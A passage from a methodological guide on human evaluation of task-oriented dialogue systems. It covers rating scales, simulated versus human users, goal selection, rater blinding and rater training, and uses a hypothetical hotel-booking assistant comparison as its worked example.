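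However, labelling takes much longer than rating whole conversations. The labels in Finch and colleagues' final set took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation, compared with 2.8 minutes for all eight whole-conversation ratings. At those rates, three raters who each handle 100 dialogues would need a total of 76 hours for labelling instead of 14 for rating. A booking panel could avoid most of the extra time, because booking dialogues are usually shorter than the 30 turns in this study and the panel could label only contradictions.

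### Three-point scales in use

*Think Before You Speak* (Zhou, Pang and colleagues, 2023) gives an idea of what happens without proper level descriptions. Four graduate students scored chat programs for engagingness and two other criteria, where 3 meant "good", 2 "moderate" and 1 "poor". Their agreement was between 0.218 and 0.354, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores still showed a benefit from the researchers' method, which raised ChatGPT's engagingness from 1.60 to 2.60 in simulated chats. A panel can detect a gap of a full point even with vague levels, but it may not detect one as small as B's 0.12 lead over A in the hypothetical study.

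*Diversifying Task-oriented Dialogue Response Generation with Prototype Guided Paraphrasing* (Lippe, Ren and colleagues, 2020) gives fuller descriptions, with two examples for each level. Crowdworkers scored replies about hotels, restaurants and trains. For naturalness, a 1 was for phrases strung together, such as "Center, ABC Street, Phone 1234". A 2 was for replies that sounded like a template, such as "The museum is located in the south. The phone number is 123000123." A 3 was for anything a person might have written.

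These examples leave little doubt about what the researchers wanted. But the museum reply would deserve a 3 for fluency in the booking example, because a visitor could understand it immediately. Anyone who copies level descriptions from another study also adopts that study's aim, which in this case was to make a system sound less mechanical.

Lippe and colleagues also allowed scores of 1.5 and 2.5 for replies that did not fit a level, so the scale really had five points, two of them without a description. The researchers expected human-written replies to score highly, but in 250 conversations these beat the new system for naturalness only 108 times, lost 98 times and tied 44 times. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Either the system wrote almost as naturally as people, or the crowdworkers could not tell the difference with this scale.

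*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) uses a three-point scale to rate programs that fix software by talking to a user. For naturalness, a 1 means that the program is hard to understand or has clear problems that might frustrate the user, a 2 means that it is mostly understandable with minor issues, and a 3 means that it is clear, concise and easy to talk to. The coherence score comes from two yes-or-no questions: whether each reply follows from what came before, and whether the replies together lead towards solving the problem. Two yeses give a 3, one gives a 2 and none gives a 1.

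People scored 360 dialogues this way, 30 from each of 12 systems, and a language-model judge scored the same dialogues. King and Flanigan measured how well the two sets of scores agreed using weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The version they used penalises a two-level difference four times as heavily as a one-level difference. Kappa was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. They suggest that coherence was lower partly because the logic of a whole dialogue is hard to judge.

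The judge was better at ranking systems. People's scores showed a statistically significant difference in naturalness for 42 of the 66 pairs of systems, and the judge put all 42 in the same order. For coherence, it matched people on 43 of 51 pairs. King and Flanigan left out the pairs that people could not clearly separate, so the remaining pairs were easier to rank. The systems, built on models from 2025, also had obvious faults. One model never replied to the user in 23–34% of its dialogues, and another often repeated parts of its hidden instructions. Thirty dialogues and three levels are enough to detect faults like these, but comparing two polished booking assistants would require more.

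### Levels for the booking assistant

The levels below follow the questions and rulings that the raters already have. The worst fault in a dialogue determines its score, so a dialogue with one serious error scores 1 even if everything else is perfect. Without this rule, some raters would let nine good replies make up for a bad one.

| Criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A conflict could change what the user books, pays or does, and the assistant has not corrected it when she accepts. *It offers a room at £135 without mentioning her £120 limit, or promises free parking when the hotel's record lists a £10 charge.* | There is an uncorrected conflict, but it would not change what she books, pays or does. *It puts the room on the second floor, then on the third, and she has not asked about stairs.* | There is no conflict, or the assistant corrects it before she accepts. *It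 says that breakfast is included, then tells her before she accepts that it costs £12.* |
| Fluency | She could not tell what a reply means, or could take it in two ways, on a point she needs for the booking. *"Two nights, double room, £105."* | She would have to read a reply twice, but would then understand it correctly. *"The double, parking for which is free and which is £105 a night, is available."* | She could understand every reply on first reading, even if it is plain or clipped. *"Booked. Ref 7QK2. Fri 12 June, 2 nights."* |
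| Engagingness | She might well give up before the booking is complete. *It asks for her dates a third time, or answers "No" to each question and never suggests what to do next.* | She would carry on, but the assistant makes her do something unnecessary. *It asks about her sightseeing plans before it books the room.* | She would carry on willingly, because each exchange brings the booking closer. *It says that the room is free and asks whether to book it.* |

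With these levels, the York dialogue gets a 1 for consistency, because the correction about breakfast came only after the guest had booked. Breakfast for two adds £24 to the £105 room, and the total of £129 a night is over her £120 limit. Two of the three raters had given the dialogue a 2, but they had no such rule to follow.

Raters can reach each consistency score by answering up to two questions. The first is whether the dialogue contains a conflict that the assistant had not corrected when the user accepted. If it doesn't, the score is 3. If it does, the second question is whether the conflict could change what the user books, pays or does. If it could, the score is 1, and otherwise 2. This adapts King and Flanigan's method for coherence, in which a 2 can stand for either of two unrelated faults. Here every 2 is a milder version of a 1.

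Raters also need a way to mark that they cannot judge a dialogue, for instance because the hotel's record is missing. Otherwise they will probably give it a 2, and nobody will be able to tell those scores from real 2s.

### Three, five or more

To choose the number of levels, the team can start with three and have the panel score about 20 dialogues from the current assistant. Subtracting the average score from 3 gives the most a rival could gain, which the team then compares with the smallest improvement it cares about. If the assistant averages 2.2 for engagingness, a rival can gain up to 0.8, which is plenty. If it averages 2.9 for fluency and the team cares about a gain of 0.1, only a rival with a perfect score could show that gain, so three levels are too few.

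In that case, the raters should go back to the dialogues that got a 3 and try to write down what makes some better than others. If they can, and they then largely agree when sorting a new batch, the team can split the top level. A four-point scale is fine, but splitting another level the same way gives five. If the raters can't describe a difference, they would only be guessing between the extra levels, so the team should use harder booking goals or count specific faults instead.

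A scale of seven or more points makes sense mainly when many people answer a broad question, such as how satisfied the users were. A slider from 0 to 100 needs a large sample and a correction for rater severity, so it is a poor choice for a panel of three. A yes-or-no label is best when a fault is either present or absent and the team wants to know how often it occurs.

A study can use different scales for different criteria. In a 2020 study that Ji and colleagues discuss, Mehri and Eskenazi used two levels for whether a reply was understandable, three for whether it was natural and five for its overall quality. For the two booking assistants, three levels would suit consistency and engagingness. Fluency is already so close to the top of the scale that the panel would learn more by marking each reply that a guest would have to read twice.

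## Producing the dialogues and showing them to raters

The two booking assistants in the hypothetical study each attempt the same 50 goals, so someone has to play the guest 100 times. A guest who gives every detail in her first message makes the assistant's job easier than one who types "hi need a room", so the raters will read quite different dialogues.

### Who plays the guest

Real users actually want to book a room. They forget to say how many people are coming, change the dates after asking a partner, and leave if the assistant wastes their time. But each wants a slightly different booking, so systems A and B would get different requests. There is also no record of what each user wanted, so raters have to infer it from the transcript.

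Paying people to pursue assigned goals solves both problems. Each person gets a card describing the booking and talks to the assistant in their own words. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play retail customers this way and allowed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, 100 dialogues would take about 15 to 17 hours. The drawback is that the bookings aren't real, so people may accept a room they would refuse if they were paying, or persist with an assistant they would normally abandon.

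A language model can play the guest at little cost, but it is an easier customer than a real person. Zhou and colleagues ran 31 simulated users through the same 165 airline and retail tasks as their 451 human participants. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but 1.0% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 15.3% of people's turns were polite, compared with 49.0% of GPT-4o's. Simulated users also tended to give names and order numbers all at once and to complain less. The same assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users.

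The panel would therefore never see some faults. If a guest has already said how many nights she is staying, raters can't tell that the assistant would have forgotten to ask. *UserProxyBench* (2026), a test of simulated users, includes one that gives its phone number before the assistant asks for it. Others invent facts or end the conversation early. The most common failure hardly affects the automatic success score.

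*Large Language Models as User-Agents for Evaluating Task-Oriented-Dialogue Systems* (Kazi, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) includes a sample dialogue in which the simulated user wants to book a three-star hotel in Cambridge for six people, for four nights from Sunday. The user asked about price, wifi and stars, the system said it had made a booking, and the user thanked it and ended the conversation. Neither side had mentioned six people, four nights or Sunday. A rater who saw only the transcript, and not the user's goal, might well give it full marks.

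The choice of simulated user also affects the results. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the assistant's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Giving A and B the same simulated user doesn't entirely solve this, because the simulator may suit one of them better. In a competition described in *The Eighth Dialog System Technology Challenge* (2019), the system that did best with a simulated user, at 88.8%, was not the one that did best with people, at 68.3%. *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* (2020) found that one system's success fell from 40.4% to 14% when people replaced the simulator, though the same system came first both times. Simulated users have since improved a great deal, but the newer results give little reason to assume they now rank assistants as people would.

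For a study of 100 dialogues, paying people to talk to the assistants seems worth the expense. The panel will spend 25 hours rating, so another 15 to 17 hours to get realistic dialogues is proportionate. If that is too much, Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for the broad comparison and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Someone who doesn't know which assistant was used should also check that each simulated guest followed its goal.

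### Choosing the goals

If the team picks goals at random from its booking records, most will probably be simple, and both assistants will get nearly everything right. It can instead decide in advance how many of each kind to include:

| Kind of goal | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20 | Two nights in York from 12 June for at most £120 a night |
| Hard to satisfy | 10 | The same, with parking, a cot and a ground-floor room |
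| Change of mind | 10 | Once the assistant offers a room, the guest moves her arrival to Saturday |
| Impossible | 10 | A room for at most £60, when the cheapest is £85 |

The card has to specify when the guest changes her mind, or one person playing her will do it before the booking and another after it. If her request is impossible, the card also has to specify what she would accept instead, or one person may give up while another pays £85. Simulated users need the same instructions. With one of the prompts that Kazi and colleagues tried, the simulated user sometimes changed its goal, for example by looking for a table in the east of Cambridge when there were none in the west.

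The success check also has to allow for tasks where the right outcome is no booking. *clem* (Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen, 2025), a framework for testing task-oriented systems under identical conditions, kept only the 117 tasks in its test set that ended in a booking. That makes success easy to check, but it leaves out every case where a good assistant should refuse. Zhou and colleagues' questionnaire had a separate answer for requests that the company's policy did not allow.

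Another way to find hard goals is to see which ones a system fails. Seshadri and colleagues ran each retail task five times with a simulated customer, sorted the tasks by the number of successes, from none to five, and took three tasks from each of the six groups. This guarantees a spread of difficulty, but the groups are rough. With customers from the United States, the assistant succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had failed all five times, and in only 39.0% at tasks it had completed three times out of five. Some improvement on the hardest tasks was to be expected, because an assistant that failed a task five times partly through bad luck will tend to do better on the next try. A team comparing A and B should not use either to sort the goals, since choosing goals that A fails would bias the comparison against A.

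If a sample has many difficult goals, its average score doesn't reflect how the assistant performs in ordinary use. Suppose an assistant averages 2.7 for consistency on simple goals and 2.0 on difficult ones. If 30 of the 50 goals are difficult, its overall average is 2.28. If only one real guest in ten has a difficult request, the average for real guests would be 2.63. Reporting the scores for simple and difficult goals separately avoids this problem.

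The same figures show why both assistants need the same goals. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A gets 30 simple goals and 20 difficult ones while B gets 20 simple and 30 difficult. A then averages 2.42 and B 2.28. This gap of 0.14 equals A's lead in consistency in the hypothetical study, yet it comes entirely from the goals. The hotel database must also be reset before each dialogue, or the first assistant may book the last room. If the same person plays a goal with both assistants, half the people should start with A and half with B, because they will be more practised the second time.

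### Reading a conversation or taking part in it

Raters can hold the conversations themselves and score them afterwards, or they can score transcripts. Raters who hold the conversations know what confused them and whether they wanted to give up. But three raters would have three different conversations, so the team could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the raters or from the dialogues. Using transcripts avoids this problem because all the raters can score the same dialogue.

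However, people who read a conversation may not judge it as its user did. Finch and Choi also compared their expert's overall ratings of the 100 competition conversations with the users' own. They had chosen 20 conversations at each user rating from 1 to 5. The expert was harsher, giving 36 conversations a 1 and only three a 5. Kappa was only 0.13, which means that the expert and the users gave the same rating to about 30 conversations, compared with 20 expected by chance. When Finch and Choi only distinguished low ratings (1 or 2) from high ones, kappa was 0.22, which works out at about 60 matches, compared with 49 expected by chance.

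With a single expert, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from reading and how much from that person's taste. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) used three outside readers per conversation, the same number as in the booking panel. The readers scored 96 open-ended chats, each about 20 messages long, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers told them to judge as if they were the user. Their agreement was below 0.25 on every criterion, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

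Even when averaged, the three readers' scores correlated only weakly with the users' own. For consistency, the correlation was 0.16 in chats about emotional experiences and 0.21 in chats about factual topics. For engagingness, which was rated only in the factual chats, it was 0.14. Deriu and colleagues reported a much higher correlation of 0.66.

Numaya and colleagues give two reasons for the poor agreement. Some criteria, such as how much one would like the conversation, depend heavily on taste. Readers of a 20-message conversation may also base their scores on different messages. A ceiling effect in the consistency scores may also have lowered alpha.

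A booking panel should do better on consistency and fluency, because its readers have a written goal, a hotel record and a description of each rating level. These help much less with engagingness. If paid people play the guests, the team can ask them to rate engagingness at the end of each dialogue.

### One reply, a whole dialogue or two side by side

Scoring each reply shows where a fault is, but some faults only appear over several replies. For example, "Breakfast is included" and "Breakfast costs £12" are each fine alone but contradict each other. Many studies show raters a single new reply at the end of a conversation between people. Finch and Choi point out that raters then cannot tell whether a system repeats itself, forgets what it said or recovers from a misunderstanding.

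*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) had the same raters score both individual replies and whole dialogues. They first rated individual replies from 1 to 3, then rated the whole dialogue on a new page. They could not go back to change their earlier ratings, which prevented them from adjusting the reply scores to fit the dialogue score.

The alternative to scoring is to show raters two dialogues and ask which is better. In *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020), crowdworkers read a user's goal and then two dialogues by different systems trying to meet it. At least three of the five workers gave the same answer on task success in 83.3% of comparisons. Much of that agreement could be due to chance. If there were three possible answers, such as one system, the other or a tie, at least three of five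 people choosing at random would agree 63% of the time.

*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tested five of these methods on the same chatbots. Crowdworkers chatted with them for six turns each way. In one method, the worker saw replies from two chatbots at every turn and chose one, which became part of the conversation. In two others, workers compared complete conversations, which the chatbots had held either with people or with themselves. In the last two, workers chatted with one chatbot, judged each of its replies and then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

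The researchers compared the chatbot BlenderBot3B with three others. One was identical except that it had no minimum reply length, one was a much smaller model, and one had no training on dialogue collections. The table gives the percentage of comparisons BlenderBot3B won on the question of which chatbot people would prefer to talk to. For the methods that rate one chatbot at a time, the researchers drew ratings at random and counted how often BlenderBot3B's were higher.

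| Method | Against shorter replies | Against a smaller model | Against no dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at each turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two conversations the chatbots held with themselves | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate each whole conversation | 58% | 60% | 71% |

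No method did best on every pair of models. Smith and colleagues suggest that a difference in length is easy to see only when two conversations are side by side. A reply that makes no sense is most obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation with a better reply next to it. The smaller model was nearly as good as the larger one, and no method clearly separated the two. Combining the results of two methods worked reasonably well on each pair, but did not always beat the better method.

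The 93% partly reflects how the researchers counted. They left out the first turn and counted each conversation as a win for the chatbot that won more turns. Counting every choice from the second turn onwards gives 82%. They also treated a higher win rate as evidence that a method was more sensitive, which assumes that BlenderBot3B really was better. That assumption is doubtful for the comparison of reply lengths. If people simply favour the longer of two replies when they see both, a booking assistant could do better in side-by-side comparisons by padding its replies.

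Rating whole dialogues one at a time suits the level descriptions best and shows whether either assistant is good enough, which a comparison cannot. A side-by-side comparison is a useful addition if the two assistants' averages are close. Choosing a reply at every turn does not suit bookings, because the conversation would switch between assistants and neither would complete a booking on its own.

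Smith and colleagues found that workers' final ratings of whole dialogues depended more on later replies than on earlier ones. The rule that the worst fault determines the score should reduce this bias, as long as raters remember the fault. Having them mark the reply that decided each score helps them remember, and when two raters disagree, the marks show whether they based their scores on different replies.

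### What to put on the screen

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) varied how much of the conversation raters could see. Three crowdworkers judged each of 40 replies from film recommendation dialogues. They decided whether the recommended film was relevant to the request and rated the reply's usefulness on a three-level scale. When rating usefulness, they could also see the user's next message. The table shows the crowdworkers' agreement, measured by kappa.

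| Shown before the reply | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of the conversation | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| The whole conversation so far | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Only the user's request | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Raters who didn't see the earlier conversation also gave higher ratings, presumably because they had no evidence against the reply. Showing the whole conversation made it harder for raters to agree on usefulness. For example, a user might say she would watch a film after saying earlier that she had already seen it. With only 40 replies, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. Siro and colleagues also had no ratings from the users, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the judgements were better.

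The user's request seems worth showing in every study, since it takes seconds to read. The booking panel also needs the full transcript, because raters can't find a contradiction between two replies if they see only one.

It also needs the hotel's record. In a 2020–21 competition for systems that booked hotels, restaurants and trains, crowdworkers talked to each system and said whether it had succeeded. They had no access to the database. As *A Hybrid Task-Oriented Dialog System with Domain and Task Adaptive Pretraining* (2021) explains, they wrote down the names, prices and reference numbers they received, and the organisers checked these afterwards. *AuGPT* (2021), which describes one of the other entries, gives the success rates before and after that check:

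| System | Crowdworkers' verdict | After the database check |
|---|---|---|
| AuGPT | 82.6% | 62.0% |
| Organisers' baseline | 82.4% | 56.8% |
| Competition winner | 79.4% | 70.2% |

The winner ranked last of the three before success was checked against the database. In about a quarter of the baseline's dialogues, people judged that it had succeeded even though its information didn't match the database. When experts examined 130 dialogues with AuGPT, invented details were by far the most common error. Raters of booking dialogues would have the same problem if they couldn't see the database record, and they could all give a 3 for consistency to an assistant that wrongly promised free parking.

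The record should be a copy from the time of the dialogue, because prices change. Raters may also need to see the assistant's tool calls (the commands it sends to search the database or make a booking) to check, for instance, whether it searched for the right dates. Zhou and colleagues displayed them in the conversation, but for a booking panel, a plain English line such as "Searched York, 12–14 June, up to £120" is easier to read than code.

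Seeing the record too early can distort a rater's fluency scores. A rater who knows from the record that £105 is the price per night may not notice that the assistant never said so. The screen should therefore show only the goal and transcript until the rater has scored fluency and engagingness, and then show the record for scoring consistency.

### Hiding names and mixing the order

Raters who know which assistant is new may look for improvements in it. The team should remove the assistants' names and other identifying details, such as a standard greeting, without changing the replies being judged. Siro and colleagues also kept the purpose of their study from the raters. Some assistants are recognisable by style alone, so it is worth asking raters at the end to guess which dialogues came from the same assistant.

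Each rater should get the dialogues in a different random order, with equal numbers from A and B in every session. Smith and colleagues found that ratings of single chatbots depended heavily on the day they collected them, perhaps because different crowdworkers were available, so they ran all four chatbots at the same time. A fixed panel avoids changes of raters, but its members can still become stricter or more tired. The two dialogues for one goal should be in separate sessions, so that raters don't score the second by comparison with the first. The order of questions can also affect ratings, and Finch and colleagues randomised theirs. The booking panel can vary only the order of fluency and engagingness, since the consistency question has to come after raters see the record.

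There is no firm rule for the length of a session. Numaya and colleagues gave their readers ten dialogues at a time, which they expected to take about 20 minutes. Siro and colleagues limited raters to ten items per batch, while Finch and colleagues allowed up to 60 conversations per rater for each task. None of them tested whether a different limit changes the scores. Ten booking dialogues at five minutes each take 50 minutes, which seems a sensible maximum for one session. Each rater would then need ten sessions.

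Showing each rater ten dialogues again in later sessions, five from each assistant, adds 50 minutes to that rater's work. Raters should not know which dialogues are repeats. If a rater's consistency scores for these dialogues average 2.6 the first time and 2.2 the second, that person has probably become stricter. Ten dialogues are enough to notice a shift this large, but not to measure a small one.

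Most mistakes in the set-up leave some trace in the data:

| Mistake | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The simulated guest did not follow the goal | Both assistants fail the same goals, and the transcripts lack details from the card |
| A and B had different goals | The gap between them shrinks among goals of similar difficulty |
| Raters could not see the record | They report almost no conflicts with the database, but a later check finds some |
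| Raters saw too little of the conversation | Scores fall when they rate some of the same replies with the full transcript |
| Raters recognised the assistants | They guess correctly far more often than chance, and one assistant leads on every criterion |
| Sessions were too long | Reading times fall and scores vary less towards the end |
| Raters became stricter over time | Repeated dialogues get lower scores the second time |

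The team can fix some of these problems afterwards. If raters could not see the record, they can score consistency again with it open. But if they scored all of system A's dialogues before any of system B's and repeated none, B's lower scores could mean either that B is worse or that the raters had become stricter, and the team cannot tell which by analysing those scores.

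## Choosing and training the raters

The hypothetical study needs three people to score its 100 dialogues. The developers' colleagues could start immediately, but they may recognise their own assistant. Outsiders have nothing to gain from either result, though they need a few hours of training to apply the level descriptions in the same way.

### What different raters notice

Published studies often give too little detail to judge how suitable their raters were. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Researchers frequently reported how they recruited people and what expertise those people had, but often left out their training, pay and command of the language. These gaps were especially common in studies that evaluated models.

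| Rater | Notices best | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' colleagues | Technical faults, such as a search for the wrong dates | Working time, but little training | They may favour their own system, and can guess what a muddled reply meant |
| Trained outsiders | Contradictions and unclear replies, once they know the levels | Pay for rating and for training | They adopt the trainer's idea of a good dialogue |
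| Subject experts, such as hotel receptionists | Wrong terms and missing questions | High hourly pay, and they are hard to recruit | They understand trade terms that puzzle guests |
| Crowdworkers | Replies that confuse an ordinary reader | Low pay per dialogue, plus checks for careless work | They tend to score generously and skim long instructions |
| Users | Whether they got what they wanted, and whether they felt like giving up | Little, if they answer at all | They can't see the database, and each judges only their own conversation |

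In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared experts with crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one person tells another about a personal problem. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings on 18 of 21 questions. After an hour of training, one group of crowdworkers still agreed less than the experts did, even on whether the listener tried to find out more.

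However, crowdworkers came closer than the experts to the speakers' own ratings on six questions about feelings, such as being understood or accepted. Their median kappa was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. Kumar and colleagues caution that crowdworkers and speakers may have agreed more because both rated generously.

The experts also agreed poorly with one another on fluency, where kappa ranged from 0.11 to 0.41. The fluency item covered both how easy the replies were to understand and how accurate the language seemed, and the experts may have weighed the two differently.

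A hotel receptionist would quickly notice that an assistant had quoted the wrong cancellation terms, but might give "non-flex, room only" a 3 for fluency because the jargon is familiar. For the booking study, trained outsiders therefore seem the best choice to rate consistency and fluency, and the people who played the guests seem the best choice to rate engagingness. A receptionist can help most by checking the rulings before the rating starts.

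Raters from outside the project can still work for the same company. In the study by Wakaki and colleagues, the six raters were employees who assisted researchers and had learned to judge dialogues by watching various systems. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.62 for whole dialogues and 0.56 for single replies. Two other employees wrote the human replies so that the raters would not know which replies came from people.

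Three outsiders would each spend four hours training and just over nine hours rating, including the repeated dialogues. Together they would cost about €990 at €25 an hour, the rate graduate students earned in *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) for labelling contributions to a public consultation.

### When developers rate their own assistant

Developers have a stake in how their own assistant scores, and they know too much about it to read its replies as a user would. If it says "your rate covers the stay", they know that £105 pays for both nights, but a guest has to guess.

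In a panel of three, one rater's slight preference can noticeably change the average. Suppose one rater helped to build assistant A, recognises its style and gives it the higher score when undecided between two adjacent levels. If this happens in 10 of A's 50 dialogues, that rater's average for A rises by 0.2 and the panel's by 0.07, half of A's 0.14 lead in consistency. Two such raters would raise the panel's average by 0.13, nearly the whole lead.

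*Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a test of how well language models sell, used eight of the company's own employees as raters, all with sales experience. They saw each transcript and the salesperson's goal, but no automatic scores and nothing that identified the model. Withholding this information makes it harder to favour a particular model, though employees may still share their company's idea of good selling.

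Developers can write dialogues with known faults, explain the tool calls and investigate low scores. They should not score their own assistant, or settle disputes about the rating levels when they know which assistant the decision would help. A team that has to use its developers as raters should recruit at least one outsider and report that person's scores separately. Readers need to know if, for example, the developers put assistant A 0.3 ahead and the outsider finds no difference.

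### A training procedure

The team first sets aside 24 dialogues for training, 12 from each assistant, with goals that are not among the main 50. In eight of them, someone changes a detail such as a price, so that there is a known conflict to find. Training then takes about four hours per rater:

1. Each rater reads the level descriptions, rulings and examples.
2. Each rater scores 12 dialogues alone, marks the reply that decided each score and writes a short reason for every 1.
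3. A coordinator puts the scores side by side.
4. The raters explain the scores on which they differ.
5. The coordinator revises any wording that caused a difference.
6. Each rater scores the other 12 dialogues alone. If they still often differ, they repeat steps 3 to 6 with new dialogues.
7. The raters score the main dialogues, including the hidden repeats, without conferring.

Raters might disagree about one of the first 12 dialogues. A guest wants a room in Durham for Saturday night, and the assistant tells her she can cancel for free until Thursday. Two replies later, it sums up the offer as "£95, breakfast included, free cancellation until Wednesday" and asks whether to book. She says yes. According to the hotel's record, Wednesday is correct.

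Rater 1 gives the dialogue a 3 for consistency because the assistant stated the right day before the guest accepted. Rater 2 gives it a 1 because the guest may miss the change, cancel on Thursday and lose £95. Rater 3 gives it a 2 because few guests cancel.

The raters in *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) score advice from 0 to 3. They have a similar trial round with ten responses and discuss any scores that differ by two points or more. On the booking panel's scale of 1 to 3, that rule would leave out every one-point difference, so the panel should discuss all differences.

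The discussion shows that rater 3 has misread the levels. A conflict gets a 1 if it could change what the guest pays, even if that is unlikely. Raters 1 and 2 have found a gap in the levels, which don't specify whether simply giving the right information later counts as correcting a mistake.

The coordinator, who does not know which assistant wrote the dialogue, rules that the assistant must make clear that its earlier statement was wrong. The Durham dialogue therefore gets a 1. The example for a 3, in which the assistant says that breakfast is included and later that it costs £12, also has to change so that the assistant admits the mistake.

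Raters' comments can improve a scale. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* cites a 2012 study by Harsch and Martin, who found that raters agreed more when they used a scale that had been revised after new raters discussed it. To test the revised wording, the booking panel needs dialogues it has not discussed. The second set includes one in which the parking charge changes from £8 to £10 without comment. If all three raters give it a 1, this shows that they can apply the new rule to at least one dialogue they have not discussed.

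Some projects need more rounds of training. *When Reviews Disagree* (2026) describes training people to find contradictions between reviews of the same scientific paper. They worked on newly chosen reviews in each round, and from the third round on, most of them matched the experts on at least 70% of the contradictions.

Dialogues with planted faults should be a minority in each training set. Davis (2014) studied how training and experience affect how raters score spoken English, and also examined whether raters judge speakers relative to one another. If people rating booking dialogues do this, a training set full of serious faults could make the main dialogues seem better than they are.

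### Catching drift

Raters can drift from the standard they have learned. In *ABCD-LINK* (2025), where people judged links between related documents, agreement in one set rose until midway through the work, then fell slightly, probably because the raters were tired.

Other teams also use hidden repeats to check individual raters. In *ESC-Skills* (2026), three people rated supportive conversations from 1 to 5, and 5% of the items appeared twice. The rule was to exclude anyone whose two scores differed by at least two points on more than 20% of the repeats. On a three-point scale, this rule would miss a rater who had started giving 2s to everything they used to give 3s.

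The booking team should also look at the direction of the changes. If a rater changes four of ten consistency scores, two up and two down, they are probably unsure about some dialogues. If all four go down, the rater may have become stricter, although four changes would all go the same way by chance one time in eight. Rereading the level descriptions and a few training dialogues before each session may help.

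A meeting partway through the work may make raters more accurate, but if it changed a ruling in the booking study, the raters would have to rescore the earlier dialogues affected. In *The GDN-CC Dataset*, four of the five annotators met after a third of the work to discuss difficult cases, and the fifth received a report. The median accuracy of one kind of label then rose from 0.63 to 0.77, but the mean rose only from 0.64 to 0.66. Practice could explain the gain, since there was no comparison group that worked without a meeting.

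### Six researchers and a change of scale

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) trained their raters in much this way for *USR*. To get human scores for testing an automatic measure of quality, they had six dialogue researchers rate chat replies. Mehri and Eskenazi decided against crowdworkers because the instructions were long and they wanted a trial round followed by a group discussion. They also wanted many scores from each rater so that they could examine individual tastes.

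The instructions included examples and fairly rigid definitions. Some people find football interesting and others do not, so the raters all had to follow the same definition of "interesting".

In the trial round, each researcher scored 30 replies from five conversations. The team calculated agreement on each criterion, met to discuss the results and refined the instructions. The criterion "maintains context", which covered whether a reply was a valid continuation of the conversation, had a two-point scale in the trial and a three-point scale afterwards. Raters can use the extra point for a reply that, for example, keeps to the subject but ignores the question.

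The main study used 60 conversations from Topical-Chat, where people discuss facts they have been reading, and 60 from Persona-Chat. Programs and people supplied 660 replies in total, and three of the researchers scored each reply on six criteria. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Scale | Topical-Chat | Persona-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0–1 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
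| Natural | 1–3 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Maintains context | 1–3 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Interesting | 1–3 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Uses knowledge | 0–1 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Overall quality | 1–5 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Raters agreed well on whether a reply used the fact or character description supplied with it, which they could check. They agreed least on which Persona-Chat replies were understandable. Nearly all the replies were understandable, so the correlation between raters depended on a few exceptions, such as a reply that used "cod" for the game *Call of Duty*, an abbreviation only some raters knew. Fluency scores in the booking study could have the same problem.

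Raters agreed closely on overall quality, even though its instructions were looser and raters weighted qualities such as naturalness differently. The replies also differed greatly in quality, which makes agreement easier. In Topical-Chat, newly written human replies averaged 4.80 out of 5, while the programs' replies averaged between 2.29 and 2.76. Mehri and Eskenazi report agreement only for the revised instructions, so their results do not show how much the discussion or the third point helped.

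In *Long-term Control for Dialogue Generation*, Ramakrishnan, Narangodage and colleagues (2022) used a similar procedure for task-oriented dialogues. They gave four annotators a pilot round, a reference sheet and examples of scores of 1, 3 and 5, and two annotators scored each dialogue. Agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.67 for diversity to 0.84 for fluency. Large differences between programs again made agreement easier, since one program averaged 1.70 out of 5 for fluency and all the others scored above 4.3.

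### Agreement before and after training

In *DementiaBank-Emotion*, Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) had raters label the emotions of people with Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. Agreement between raters in the first batch was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.094. The researchers then held a workshop on disputed cases. Raters had been reacting to words such as "robbing" a cookie jar even when the speaker's voice was flat, so the group agreed to judge by the voice and label flat speech "neutral". Kappa rose to 0.313 in the second batch and fell to 0.231 in the third.

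The workshop may have helped, but the raters also differed between batches. Clinical experts labelled the first batch, a professor of business joined some of them for the second, and a technical team labelled the third. Four raters labelled recordings of healthy people without a separate workshop, and the share of utterances they labelled as emotional ranged from 5% to 26%. Kappa was 0.254 after the researchers excluded one new rater whose labels diverged from the others'. Such an exclusion usually raises agreement, even if the excluded rater was right.

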